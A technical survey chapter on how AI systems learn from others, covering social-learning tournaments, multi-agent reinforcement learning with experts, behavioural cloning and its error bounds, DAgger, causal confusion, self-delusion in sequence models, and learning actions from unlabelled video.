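In a computer tournament, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, put that question to anyone who cared to enter. They offered €10,000 for the best strategy and received 104 entries. Each agent in the simulation could learn up to 100 behaviours, most of which paid little and a few of which paid a lot. The payoffs changed from time to time. In every round an agent made one of three moves:

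- *Innovate* revealed the exact payoff of a randomly chosen behaviour that the agent didn't yet know.
- *Observe* showed a behaviour that another agent was using and roughly what it earned, with occasional errors.
- *Exploit* used a behaviour that the agent already knew and collected the payoff.

Agents earned only when they played Exploit, so they earned nothing in a round spent on either kind of learning. They died at random, with a 1 in 50 chance each round. Those with higher average earnings were more likely to have offspring, which usually inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a run. The entries first competed in pairs, then the best ten competed together under a range of conditions.

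Most existing theory predicted that a mixture of innovating and observing would do best. The winning strategy, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observing. When the organisers changed it so that it could only innovate, it came last among the finalists.

Observing was not an easy option. In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour it saw. Copying paid because other agents had already filtered what there was to see. An agent playing Exploit normally used the best behaviour it knew, so an observer saw other agents' best finds and not a random sample. A little arithmetic shows how much this is worth. If the average payoff is 1, innovating yields 1 on average. With the tournament's distribution of payoffs, the better of two behaviours yields 1.5 on average, and the best of five yields

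1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.3

When the organisers removed this filtering, strategies that relied on copying did badly. This gives a seed AI a reason to consider how a demonstration was produced. A programmer has already filtered her wrong guesses out of the repair she publishes, but a recording of her work includes them. The recording may still be better for learning how to find a bug, but a learner shouldn't trust every step in it equally.

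The best strategies were also good at timing. They spent few rounds learning, and did much of it just after payoffs had dropped, which suggested that the environment had changed. Discountmachine trusted old information less than new. If it had learned i rounds ago that a behaviour paid w, it estimated the current payoff as

w(1 − p)ⁱ + m(1 − (1 − p)ⁱ)

where p is the estimated chance per round that a payoff changes and m is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. For example, a payoff of 10 seen 20 rounds ago, with p = 0.05 and m = 2, is now worth about 4.9.

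Copying kept its advantage when the organisers made observation more error-prone. A version of discountmachine that could only innovate gained a foothold against the original only once each payoff had about an even chance of changing every round. Among the ten finalists, however, strategies that did better in the competition tended to earn less for their agents when everyone in the population used the same strategy.

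*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a later tournament that simulated culture building up through collective improvement. According to the paper's full title, complex products of such improvement favour "conformist outcomes, blind copying, and hyper-credulity". This fits the children's behaviour with the puzzle box better than the chimpanzees'.

Rendell and colleagues' tournament is more useful for deciding when to copy than whom. The agents couldn't recognise each other, so they couldn't seek out a successful one, and any given behaviour earned every agent the same reward. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) points out that when a task is new to everybody there may be no expert, and that one learner's expert may not be an expert for another. For example, a programmer who is excellent at databases could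 be a poor guide for a learner working on calendars.

Researchers have described at least 26 rules that people seem to use for choosing whom to copy, such as "copy the majority" and "copy successful others". *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that one simple mechanism, learning from reward which social information is worth using, explains key parts of this collection. If that is right, a builder might not have to write the rules into the seed, because the system could learn them.

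### Agents that ignore experts

In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) put a novice that learns by reinforcement among experts to see whether it would start to use them. In a small grid world called Goal Cycle, an agent had to visit three identical-looking tiles in the right order, which changed between episodes. It earned 1 for the first tile it reached and 1 for each further tile in the correct order, and lost 1.5 for a wrong one. Nothing in the reward encouraged copying. Experts moved around in the same world and turned from red to blue as they earned rewards, so a novice could see who was doing well.

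Novices with ordinary reinforcement learning took no notice. They stepped on one tile, collected their single point and stopped, just as agents trained alone did. Ndousse and colleagues explain why with a simpler example. Suppose a novice sees an expert open a door but earns nothing itself in that episode. The learning rule adjusts the policy in proportion to

Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Rₜ

where Rₜ is the reward that the novice collects after step t and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the policy. If every Rₜ is zero, the whole sum is zero, and the novice learns nothing from having seen the door open.

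To fix this, they made the novice also predict what it would see next, and penalised the difference between the prediction and what it saw. An expert opening a door is hard to predict, so the novice now learned something from it with or without a reward. To predict well, it also had to form some idea of how the expert behaved. Most novices trained this way did better than the experts. These novices waited while an expert tried out the tiles and incurred the penalties, then followed once it had found the right order. With less skilled experts, novices still did better than agents trained alone, but only one in five surpassed its expert.

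Part of what the novices had learned was a habit of watching experts. Ndousse and colleagues moved them into new worlds with new experts, including a version with four tiles and a maze. The novices did better there than agents trained to imitate the original experts, as those agents could only repeat what had worked before. But the habit depended on the training environment. When the experimenters removed the penalty for a wrong tile, novices didn't learn to rely on experts, because they lost little by trying tiles themselves.

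The failure in *The SocialAI School* probably has a similar explanation. In its grid world, a scripted peer showed how to get an apple out of an object, for instance by pushing it or switching it on, and then put everything back. The agent could earn the apple by doing the same, but a wrong attempt locked the object for the rest of the episode. The three agents got bonuses of different sizes for seeing new things, to encourage exploration. With a large bonus, the agent paid so much attention to the peer that it neglected the apple. With a small one, it solved all five training problems by working out each object for itself. Neither approach helped in the test, where the object was an unfamiliar door and the peer's demonstration was the only clue to how it worked.

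The agent could memorize all five objects, so it had no need to watch other agents. In Goal Cycle, the right order kept changing and mistakes were heavily penalized, so other agents were worth watching. The two experiments suggest that reward can teach an agent to learn from its peers, but only if training repeatedly gives it problems that are easier to solve by watching.

### When the demonstrator leaves

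An agent can also rely on its peers too much. Ndousse and colleagues tested one of their novices alone at intervals during training. At first it could solve the three-tile task by exploring on its own. After about 500,000 episodes, always with experts, its solo scores had fallen, and it no longer explored without anyone to follow. Only the solo tests revealed this, because its scores with experts were still rising.

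Ndousse and colleagues then changed training so that the agent was alone in 75% of episodes. It recovered its ability to work alone and could still follow experts when they were present. It also outperformed agents that had trained alone from the start, which had never found the right strategy.

A Google DeepMind team took the idea further in a three-dimensional version of the game. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, wanted an agent that could watch a demonstration once, in a world it had never seen, and then carry on after the demonstrator had left. They measured this with a score for cultural transmission:

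CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score. A_full, A_half and A_solo are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, for the first half only, and not at all. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing has A_full = E, A_half = E/2 and A_solo = 0, which gives 0.75. If it also continued to perform equally well after the expert left, it would get 1.

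Besides reinforcement learning, the agent needed a memory, an expert to watch, and an extra training task of predicting where the expert was. For more complicated worlds, it also needed training worlds that became harder as it improved. Finally, the expert had to disappear and reappear at random during training, so that the agent learned to remember the route instead of only following the expert. An agent trained with the expert always present failed as soon as the expert left. One trained with the disappearances repeated the route for several further periods, each as long as the demonstration, even though its training episodes had lasted only two such periods.

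In a simpler world, the agent learned in distinct phases. It first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order by trial and error without help. An agent trained without an expert never got that far. Watching the expert was thus a step towards independence, and a seed AI would need roughly the same progression.

The agent also followed the expert when it demonstrated a wrong route, and kept repeating the mistake after the expert had gone. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with experts that were almost always right, and suggest adding some that make mistakes or have other aims. They couldn't tell whether the agent had remembered a path through space or the order of the goals, which is close to the difference between imitation and emulation. To find out, they propose moving the goals when the expert leaves. The only human demonstrator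 in the tests was a member of the team.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

These successes all came from games about visiting places in the right order. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) tested a game modelled on Minecraft, where agents gather materials, make tools and fend off monsters. Agents that could see experts reached about 14.4 of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with 15.4 for agents that couldn't. Adding a prediction task like Ndousse and colleagues' raised the first figure to 15.4. The cultural transmission score was indistinguishable from zero in both cases.

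However, the experts themselves reached only 15.8, so even a novice that matched them perfectly would have had a transmission score of about 0.03, well within the margin of error. The experiment shows that these agents didn't need experts, but not whether they could have learned from much better ones. In a separate test, agents that were all learning from scratch helped each other by accident. When one used a crafting table, it was another agent's table more than 90% of the time.

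Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, revisited the 2010 tournament with language models as players. Ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs. In each round, an agent could look at a peer's last choice and its payoff, but thinking about whom to watch drew on the same token allowance as making its own choice. A simple algorithm that balanced trying new sources and options against using good ones earned more when it could watch peers. None of the three language models showed a clear gain, and one, GPT-OSS-20B, earned about half as much reward per token as it did alone.

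Language-model agents can copy good options and still fail to reliably outperform solo learners. In 93% of the cases that Jha and colleagues could compare, the option that a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied was better than the best it had found for itself. But the agents explored less once they could copy, and some deliberated so long that they had no tokens left to choose. Qwen3-14B agents completed their choice in 81% of rounds with peers to watch and in 98% without. Reserving tokens for the choice fixed that problem, but the three models tested still had no reliable advantage over solo learners. All three were fairly small, and stronger models may manage their attention better.

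In a second experiment, agents wrote and revised instructions for themselves, called skill files, and could copy each other's. Here timing mattered. Jha and colleagues gave each agent four chances to observe a peer, either all within the first ten rounds or spread over the whole run. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, spreading them out raised final accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. When agents observed early, about a fifth of the skill files they copied were still the one everyone had started with, compared with only about 4% when the observations were spread out. Choosing peers by how much copying them had helped so far showed no clear advantage over choosing at random, perhaps because copying soon left all the peers with nearly the same skills.

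## Cloning recorded behaviour and correcting its errors

Once a builder has decided whom the learner should watch, it still has to turn the recordings into a policy. Behavioural cloning does this in three steps:

1. *Collect.* Cut the recordings into pairs (s, a) of situation and action. This requires a record of the actions, which ordinary video doesn't have.
2. *Fit.* Minimise the loss −Σ log π(a | s) over all pairs. A recorded action to which the policy gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.
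3. *Deploy.* Stop training and let the policy choose the actions.

The first two steps are ordinary supervised learning, much like training a program to label photographs. In the third step, unlike in photograph labelling, a mistake changes what the program sees next. If the calendar agent opens the wrong file, it has to continue with that file open, a situation the programmer it learned from may never have been in. This mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is called *distribution shift*.

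### ALVINN

ALVINN, the Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes the first version, which learned from simulated images of roads. The simulation took hours to run and would have been very hard to extend to busier roads, so Pomerleau next trained the network directly on a person's driving. The network took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image as input, and its 30 output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

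*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes two problems Pomerleau had to solve before the network could learn this way. The first was that a person keeps the van in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of steering back to the middle. When the network drove, it would sometimes drift to one side, and it hadn't learned how to recover. The second was that a long straight stretch near the end of training would undo what the network had learned about taking curves.

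To solve the first problem, Pomerleau's software made 14 more images from each camera image. These showed the road as it would look with the van up to 1.25 metres to either side and turned by up to 6 degrees. For each image, a simple formula supplied the steering that would bring the van back to where the driver was heading. To solve the second, he trained on a pool of 200 examples and replaced 15 at a time, choosing old ones with steering directions similar to the new ones. Examples of curves therefore stayed in the pool while the van drove straight.

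After training on about five minutes of a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. It drove on dirt roads, a bicycle path and a lined highway for up to half a mile at a time.

The extra images were easy to produce because geometry determines how the view changes when a camera moves sideways. Most tasks have no such formula. Nobody can calculate what the calendar agent's screen would look like after each possible mistake and how the programmer would have responded.

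### How errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with an average probability of e per step, measured in situations from the demonstrator's own runs. If mistakes had no further consequences, the policy would make an average of Te mistakes in a run of T steps.

In the worst case, the first mistake takes the learner somewhere the recordings never went, and it gets every remaining step wrong. Let eₜ be the error rate at step t, so that the eₜ add up to Te. Until its first mistake, the learner is still in the demonstrator's situations, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most eₜ. That mistake can spoil at most the T − t + 1 steps that are left. The expected cost is therefore at most

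Σₜ eₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σₜ eₜ = T²e

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length when errors compound this way. For a task of T = 100 steps and an error rate of e = 0.001, the bound is 10 mistakes per run on average, compared with 0.1 if errors don't compound. The average reaches 10 only if all the errors come at the first step, so that one run in ten goes wrong immediately and stays wrong for all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly, the worst case is about 5. With T = 1,000 and the same error rate, the bound is 1,000 mistakes, which is no limit at all because the task has only 1,000 steps.

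The bound describes the worst case, and a mistake that the learner can easily undo adds much less to the total error. But tasks with quadratic growth exist, and milder forms of the problem are easy to produce. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple controller to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track from which the kart could fall. Training on more laps by the human expert didn't make the kart fall less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player kept getting stuck against obstacles because its expert always jumped from a good distance away, so the recordings never showed Mario right next to one.

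### DAgger and its price

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect the missing examples by letting the learner make its mistakes and then asking the expert about them. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
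4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert may also take some of the actions, so that a poor learner doesn't fill the data with thousands of examples of being stuck in the same place.

After enough rounds, roughly in proportion to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies

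C(π) ≤ C(π_E) + uTe′ + a constant

where C is the expected total cost of a run and π_E is the expert's policy. The error rate e′ is that of the best single policy on the situations collected over all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1 and e′ is 0.001, the middle term for 100 steps is 0.1, the figure for errors that don't compound. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u is as large as T and the quadratic growth is back. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which simple controllers can have but neural networks don't.

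DAgger worked well in both games. On the race track, with one lap of new data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually shifted control from the expert to the learner, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The Mario agent learned to get free of obstacles because the later rounds contained many situations in which it was stuck.

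Correcting errors this way requires an expert who is available throughout training. Over 20 rounds in the Mario experiment, the expert had to supply the right buttons for about 100,000 situations, which it could do because it was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. A human programmer would find this workload intolerable, but a more capable AI model can do much the same job by grading a student's own attempts. The learner also has to make its mistakes in the world, which is harmless in the kart-racing game, where a fallen kart is put back on the track, but would mean a crash in a real car.

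The coin flips in Ortega's theorem give similar protection, because the chef sometimes has to act in a kitchen the learner has already messed up.

### When the penalty disappears

The quadratic bound became a standard argument for using DAgger despite its extra requirements. However, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that plain cloning with the log loss from step 2 above can avoid the penalty for long tasks.

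The older argument starts from the error rate per step. It multiplies this by T because the first mistake could come at any step, and by T again because that mistake can affect every later step. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that a run departs from the demonstrator at any step, so they don't need the first factor of T. Log loss suits this approach because the log probabilities of the single steps add up to the log probability of the whole run. In a 1,000-step run, a policy that almost rules out one of the demonstrator's actions gets a heavy penalty even if it predicts the other 999 perfectly. Because the learner and the demonstrator are in the same situations until they first differ, the demonstrator's recordings are enough to estimate how often their runs will differ.

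For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J is the expected total reward, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could represent, and n is the number of recorded runs. The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound. Suppose that 1,000 bits are enough to specify any of the learner's policies, that a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that δ is 0.01. To guarantee a success rate within 0.1 of the demonstrator's, the learner needs about 56,000 recorded runs, whether they last 100 steps or 10,000. That is a lot of recordings for such a small policy, but the constants in bounds of this kind are usually much larger than necessary.

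The result depends on three conditions:

- The demonstrator's policy is among those the learner can represent.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. With a separate policy for every step, ln |Π| grows with T and the penalty returns.
- The total reward stays bounded as runs get longer. If every step can earn a reward, the possible loss grows in proportion to T.

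When the first two conditions hold, being able to query an expert during training can't improve the guarantee in general, though it can help a lot in particular tasks. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but a wrong first move is easy to correct. DAgger learns the correction quickly, while a learner with only recordings has to learn to imitate the first move itself.

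Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap in reward between the cloned policy and its expert did not grow with longer runs. In a third task, closing a string of open brackets in the right order, the gap was larger for longer strings. They attribute this to the more complex policy the expert needed for longer strings.

The first condition is the doubtful one for a seed AI. When the programmer opens a file because she remembers last year's repair, her choice depends on something that isn't in the recording. No policy that sees only her screen can match hers exactly, and with only an approximate match, the penalty for length can return.

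### Continuous actions

A learner that sets a steering angle can't match the demonstrator exactly, as one that chooses among commands can. If the right angle is 12.30 degrees, it will produce 12.31 or 12.298. The last proof counts any such difference as a departure from the demonstrator, so the learner departs in practically every run and the proof guarantees nothing useful. How much harm these small differences do depends on how the physical system responds to them.

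Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a copy's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, even when the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and disturbances die out by themselves if nobody acts. In the tasks they constructed, a smooth copy's error when acting is at least 1.05^T times its error on the recordings, up to a constant and a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result holds for any algorithm that learns only from the demonstrator's data, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice.

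A simplified version of their argument shows where the growth comes from. Let x be the distance from where the system should be, and let each step change it to

x′ = 1.05 ξ x + u

where u is the learner's action and ξ is either +1 or −1. The demonstrator always keeps x at exactly 0, so the recordings never reveal which it is. The learner makes a slight error and finds itself at x = 0.001. Close to zero, any smooth policy is roughly u = kx, so each step multiplies x by k + 1.05 or by k − 1.05, depending on ξ. No choice of k makes both factors smaller than 1.05 in size. With k = 0, the distance after 100 steps is 0.13. With k = −1.05, it vanishes at once if ξ is +1, but more than doubles at every step if ξ is −1.

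The system in this version is unstable if left alone. The full proof is more surprising because it uses systems that settle down on their own. Even then, a smooth copy that imitates the demonstrator where her actions were recorded must destabilise one of two possible systems. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, random actions eventually did better than every trained policy they tried. During training, a cloned policy got worse at controlling the system even as it got better at predicting the demonstrator's actions.

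Several methods can limit this growth in error. In the simplified example, a policy with a memory could work out ξ by comparing its last action with what happened next. *Action chunking*, which is common in robotics, has the policy choose several actions at once and carry them out before observing again, so it reacts less often to its own small errors. *Diffusion policies*, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, also did better than plain cloning. Another option is to vary the demonstrations so that they show how the demonstrator responds to disturbances, as Pomerleau's shifted images did in software. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and more varied data as the two main remedies. However, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for some unstable systems with many dimensions,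 no method based on demonstrations alone avoids exponential growth in error.

The optimistic and pessimistic results both allow the learner to represent the demonstrator's policy. They differ in these assumptions:

| | No growth with T | Exponential growth with T |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The learner can match them exactly | The learner can only come close |
| Learner's policy | Any kind, with the same parameters at every step | Smooth, without memory, and with the same amount of noise everywhere |
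| Demonstrations | Enough runs for the number of possible policies | Too narrow to show how the system responds to errors |

The pessimistic result shows that some tasks are bad for cloning, but not that most are. In Foster and colleagues' walking task, which also has continuous actions, longer runs did no harm. Still, plain cloning suits an agent that types commands better than a robot arm, so it should work better for a seed AI that starts with software than for one that starts with a body.

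### Learning the wrong cause

A policy can predict the demonstrator's actions very well and still have learned the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's input shows the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network's input shows only the road. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking almost perfectly. On the road, it never brakes for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after it brakes. The second network drives well, even though it has less information.

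This is *causal confusion*, in which the policy treats an effect of the action, or something that merely accompanies it, as its cause. Ordinary validation doesn't catch the mistake, because the light and the braking also go together in recordings held out from training. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulator. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted the held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it covered only about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions.

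A cloned policy is especially likely to mistake the demonstrator's previous action for the cause of the next one. If a driver changes what she is doing once in 50 steps, a policy that always repeats the last action matches her 98% of the time, but once it has stopped at a red light it never moves again. This is the *copycat problem*, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies as a widespread form of causal confusion. A software agent could have the same problem. Programmers often run several searches in a row, so an agent that copies them might keep searching once it has started.

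More recordings of the same kind may not help, since they contain the same coincidence. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several simple control tasks, the cloned policies either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those cloned without it or never caught up. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case where copying part of the input solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of data removes the shortcut.

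Recordings made under different conditions can help. One of Pomerleau's networks learned to drive along a dirt road with a ditch on the right, then swerved from side to side when it drove back the other way. It had been steering mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left. Training on recordings from both directions would have made the ditch a much less useful guide.

de Haan and colleagues' own remedy is to test the possible causes. They train a single network that can base its actions on any subset of the inputs, so that n inputs give 2ⁿ candidate policies. They then find the best subset in one of two ways. One is to ask the expert about the situations in which the candidates disagree most, which took far fewer questions than DAgger. The other is to let candidates act and compare the rewards they earn. Either way, the learner needs something that the recordings don't contain.

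### Taking one's own guess as evidence

Another failure affects sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item from everything that came before. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert is told where the prize is, so she always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of her choices without seeing what she was told.

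As a spectator, the model predicts correctly. If the expert opens box 1, it infers that the prize is there. When the model has to choose for itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. That choice becomes part of the history it predicts from, and in all the recordings, whoever opened box 1 found the prize. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, although the right probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

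More recordings would only strengthen the false belief, since the prize really was there every time the expert opened a box. The model's mistake is to treat its own action as though a well-informed expert had chosen it. Let θ be the unknown fact, a the action and o what the model then observes. The wrong and right ways for the model to update its belief are

wrong: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

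right: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means the model set the action itself. The correct version leaves out P(a | θ), the evidence an informed person's choice would have given.

The delusion can also outweigh real evidence. Suppose the calendar bug is equally likely to be in file A or file B, and that the programmer in the recordings knew where to look and opened the right file 95% of the time. The agent doesn't know where the bug is, and opens A. What it finds there is four times as likely if the bug is in B, so it should now give A a probability of 20%. If it also counts its own choice as evidence, A and B get weights of 0.95 × 0.2 and 0.05 × 0.8, and it ends up 83% sure that the bug is in A.

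The problem disappears if the situation already shows what the expert knew, for instance because the bug report names the file. In other cases, Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn the difference through training. When the model has acted for itself, it should be trained on what the expert would have done in its place, which again requires an expert who can answer. A model trained only on finished recordings doesn't get those answers, and recordings of people who knew more than they wrote down are very common.

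### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Demonstrations are still one of the most popular ways to train robots, and action chunking and diffusion policies are now common. Many newer systems are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Demonstrations can teach such a model a broad range of skills, but they don't reliably teach it to follow instructions.

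*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* lists several recent examples of causal confusion in robots. Irrelevant objects in the demonstrations mislead policies that work from camera images. Some general-purpose policies associate actions with a particular camera position and ignore the instruction, and vision-language-action models often hardly react when someone changes the wording. One explanation is that an image contains so much more detail than a short sentence that the model can predict the demonstrator's movements from the image alone. If every demonstration in one kitchen involves picking up the red cup, the model can predict that movement from the image of the kitchen without using the word "red".

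Each of these problems has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one also works for another. The general remedy is still to let the robot act and ask an expert what to do in the situations it gets into, as in DAgger. This gives the robot examples of its own errors and their corrections, which the recordings lack, but it takes far more effort than cloning existing recordings.

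Some robots learn from demonstrations of one task after another. The main danger is forgetting, the same problem that ALVINN had on straight roads. *Lifelong Imitation Learning with Multimodal Latent Replay and Incremental Adjustment* updates Pomerleau's pool of old examples by storing compressed records of earlier images, instructions and robot positions, and training on them while the robot learns new tasks. The method set a record on LIBERO, a set of benchmarks for learning robot tasks in sequence.

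### Replay or recombination

*Beyond Mimicry* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues, 2026) argues that such improvements miss the main problem, which is that imitation learning has been pursuing the wrong objective. It rewards a learner for reproducing demonstrations, so it produces "sophisticated memorisation machines" that fail when the context changes. A child who watches an adult stack blocks learns to grasp, lift and place, and can then build towers that nobody has shown her. The paper argues that researchers should judge learners by whether they can recombine skills in this way.

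They distinguish three abilities that an ordinary success rate combines. A learner that has seen towers of two blocks might be able to stack them in a new order, build a taller tower, or use a block of a new colour, but being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the others. They also propose measuring how far a task can differ from the training tasks before the learner fails. If SR(d) is the success rate at distance d, the *generalisation boundary* for a required success rate p is the largest d at which SR(d) ≥ p. For simple tasks, d can be the number of changes to a description. Going from red, blue, green to red, yellow, green takes one deletion and one insertion, so d = 2.

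An invented example shows what this adds to an average:

| Distance from training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Learner B | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 60% |

With p = 90%, the boundary is 1 for A and 0 for B. With p = 50%, it is 1 for A and 2 for B. A is better for work that closely resembles its training, and B is better for work that varies more.

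The proposed measures are useful, but the diagnosis is overstated. *Beyond Mimicry* is a position paper without experiments. Its claim that current methods learn only superficial associations fits poorly with language models, which learn mostly by cloning and regularly combine what they have learned in ways that no single text demonstrated. The same loss can lead to memorisation or recombination, depending on how varied the demonstrations are and whether the learner has the capacity to memorise them. Robots can also learn reusable skills from demonstrations. *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes a method that looks for segments that recur across demonstrations, stores them in a library of skills, and adds to the library as new tasks arrive. Gavenski and colleagues acknowledge work of this kind, but object that it usually fixes in advance how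 the skills may be combined.

A builder should test recombination directly, because a seed AI that can only replay its recordings is useless as soon as its tasks change. But recombination also makes the system harder to check. As Gavenski and colleagues note, a learner that combines skills freely may discover harmful behaviour that nobody demonstrated. For example, an agent could learn from one recording to delete temporary files and from another to work on a live database. Both skills are harmless, but an agent that combined them could delete data from the live database. Its builder would therefore have to test combinations of skills as well as inspect the recordings, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of skills.

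## Learning from records that omit the actions

Behavioural cloning requires data on the demonstrator's actions, which most records omit. A screen recording of the programmer shows files opening and text appearing, but not which keys she pressed or what she was thinking. Training a system on such material requires filling in what is missing, which is fairly easy for keystrokes, harder for the movements of a different body, and hardest for thoughts.

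### Inferring the actions

The most direct method is to train a second model, called an *inverse dynamics model*, to estimate what the person did at a given moment from the frames before and after it. If a "K" appears on the screen, she probably pressed the K key. The model learns from a small set of recordings that include the actions, then labels a much larger set that omits them.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used this method at OpenAI to train an agent to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard:

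1. Contractors played the game while software recorded their keys and mouse. The best inverse dynamics model learned from 1,962 hours of this.
2. On recordings held out from training, the model got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements.
3. The team found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos online. They kept about 70,000 hours after filtering out segments with logos, players' faces or the wrong game mode.
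4. The model labelled these videos, and the team trained a policy on them by ordinary behavioural cloning.

Let oₜ be the frame and aₜ the action at time t. The inverse dynamics model estimates p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T) from the whole video, whereas the policy π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) uses only the frames up to time t. Inferring an action from the whole video is easier because it only requires learning how the game responds to each key, while the policy must predict what a player will decide to do. The inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to predict actions equally well. In a later test, labels from an inverse dynamics model trained on only 100 hours of data were about as useful as those from the best one.

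Cloning alone produced an agent that could swim, hunt animals, cut down trees and occasionally make a crafting table, which players need to make most tools. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further cloning on recordings of people building a first house, it could make stone tools.

Baker and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. An agent that started from random actions got almost nowhere. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and if each has an even chance, the odds are about one in a billion billion. A second agent could reach the rewards because it started from the cloned policy, which had been further trained to imitate videos of the early game. After about 1.3 million episodes of practice, it found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes and made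 a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Training included a penalty for moving too far from the cloned policy, without which the agent forgot skills before they became useful.

The same method now works for ordinary software. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) recovers clicks, drags, scrolls and typing from screen recordings such as web tutorials. In *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, Standard Intelligence reports training an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of labelled recordings and using it to label 11 million hours. In the company's tests, training on the inferred labels gave better mouse control than training on true labels from contractors, but typing improved more slowly, probably because the inferred labels contained more mistakes.

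This is very useful for a seed AI that starts with software, because people have already recorded millions of hours of work on screens. But an inverse dynamics model can recover only actions that leave a visible trace, and it needs labelled examples from a similar interface.

### A code for actions nobody recorded

A *latent action model* needs no labelled examples at first. It has two parts, which learn together. One looks at two successive frames, xₜ and xₜ₊₁, and produces a short code zₜ for the change between them. The other predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Training minimises

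|xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, zₜ)|, where zₜ = g(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The code has to be small, because otherwise g could copy the whole next frame into it. If the size limit is right, the shortest way to describe the change is often to describe what somebody did. The predictor f is then a *world model*, which predicts what happens after a given action.

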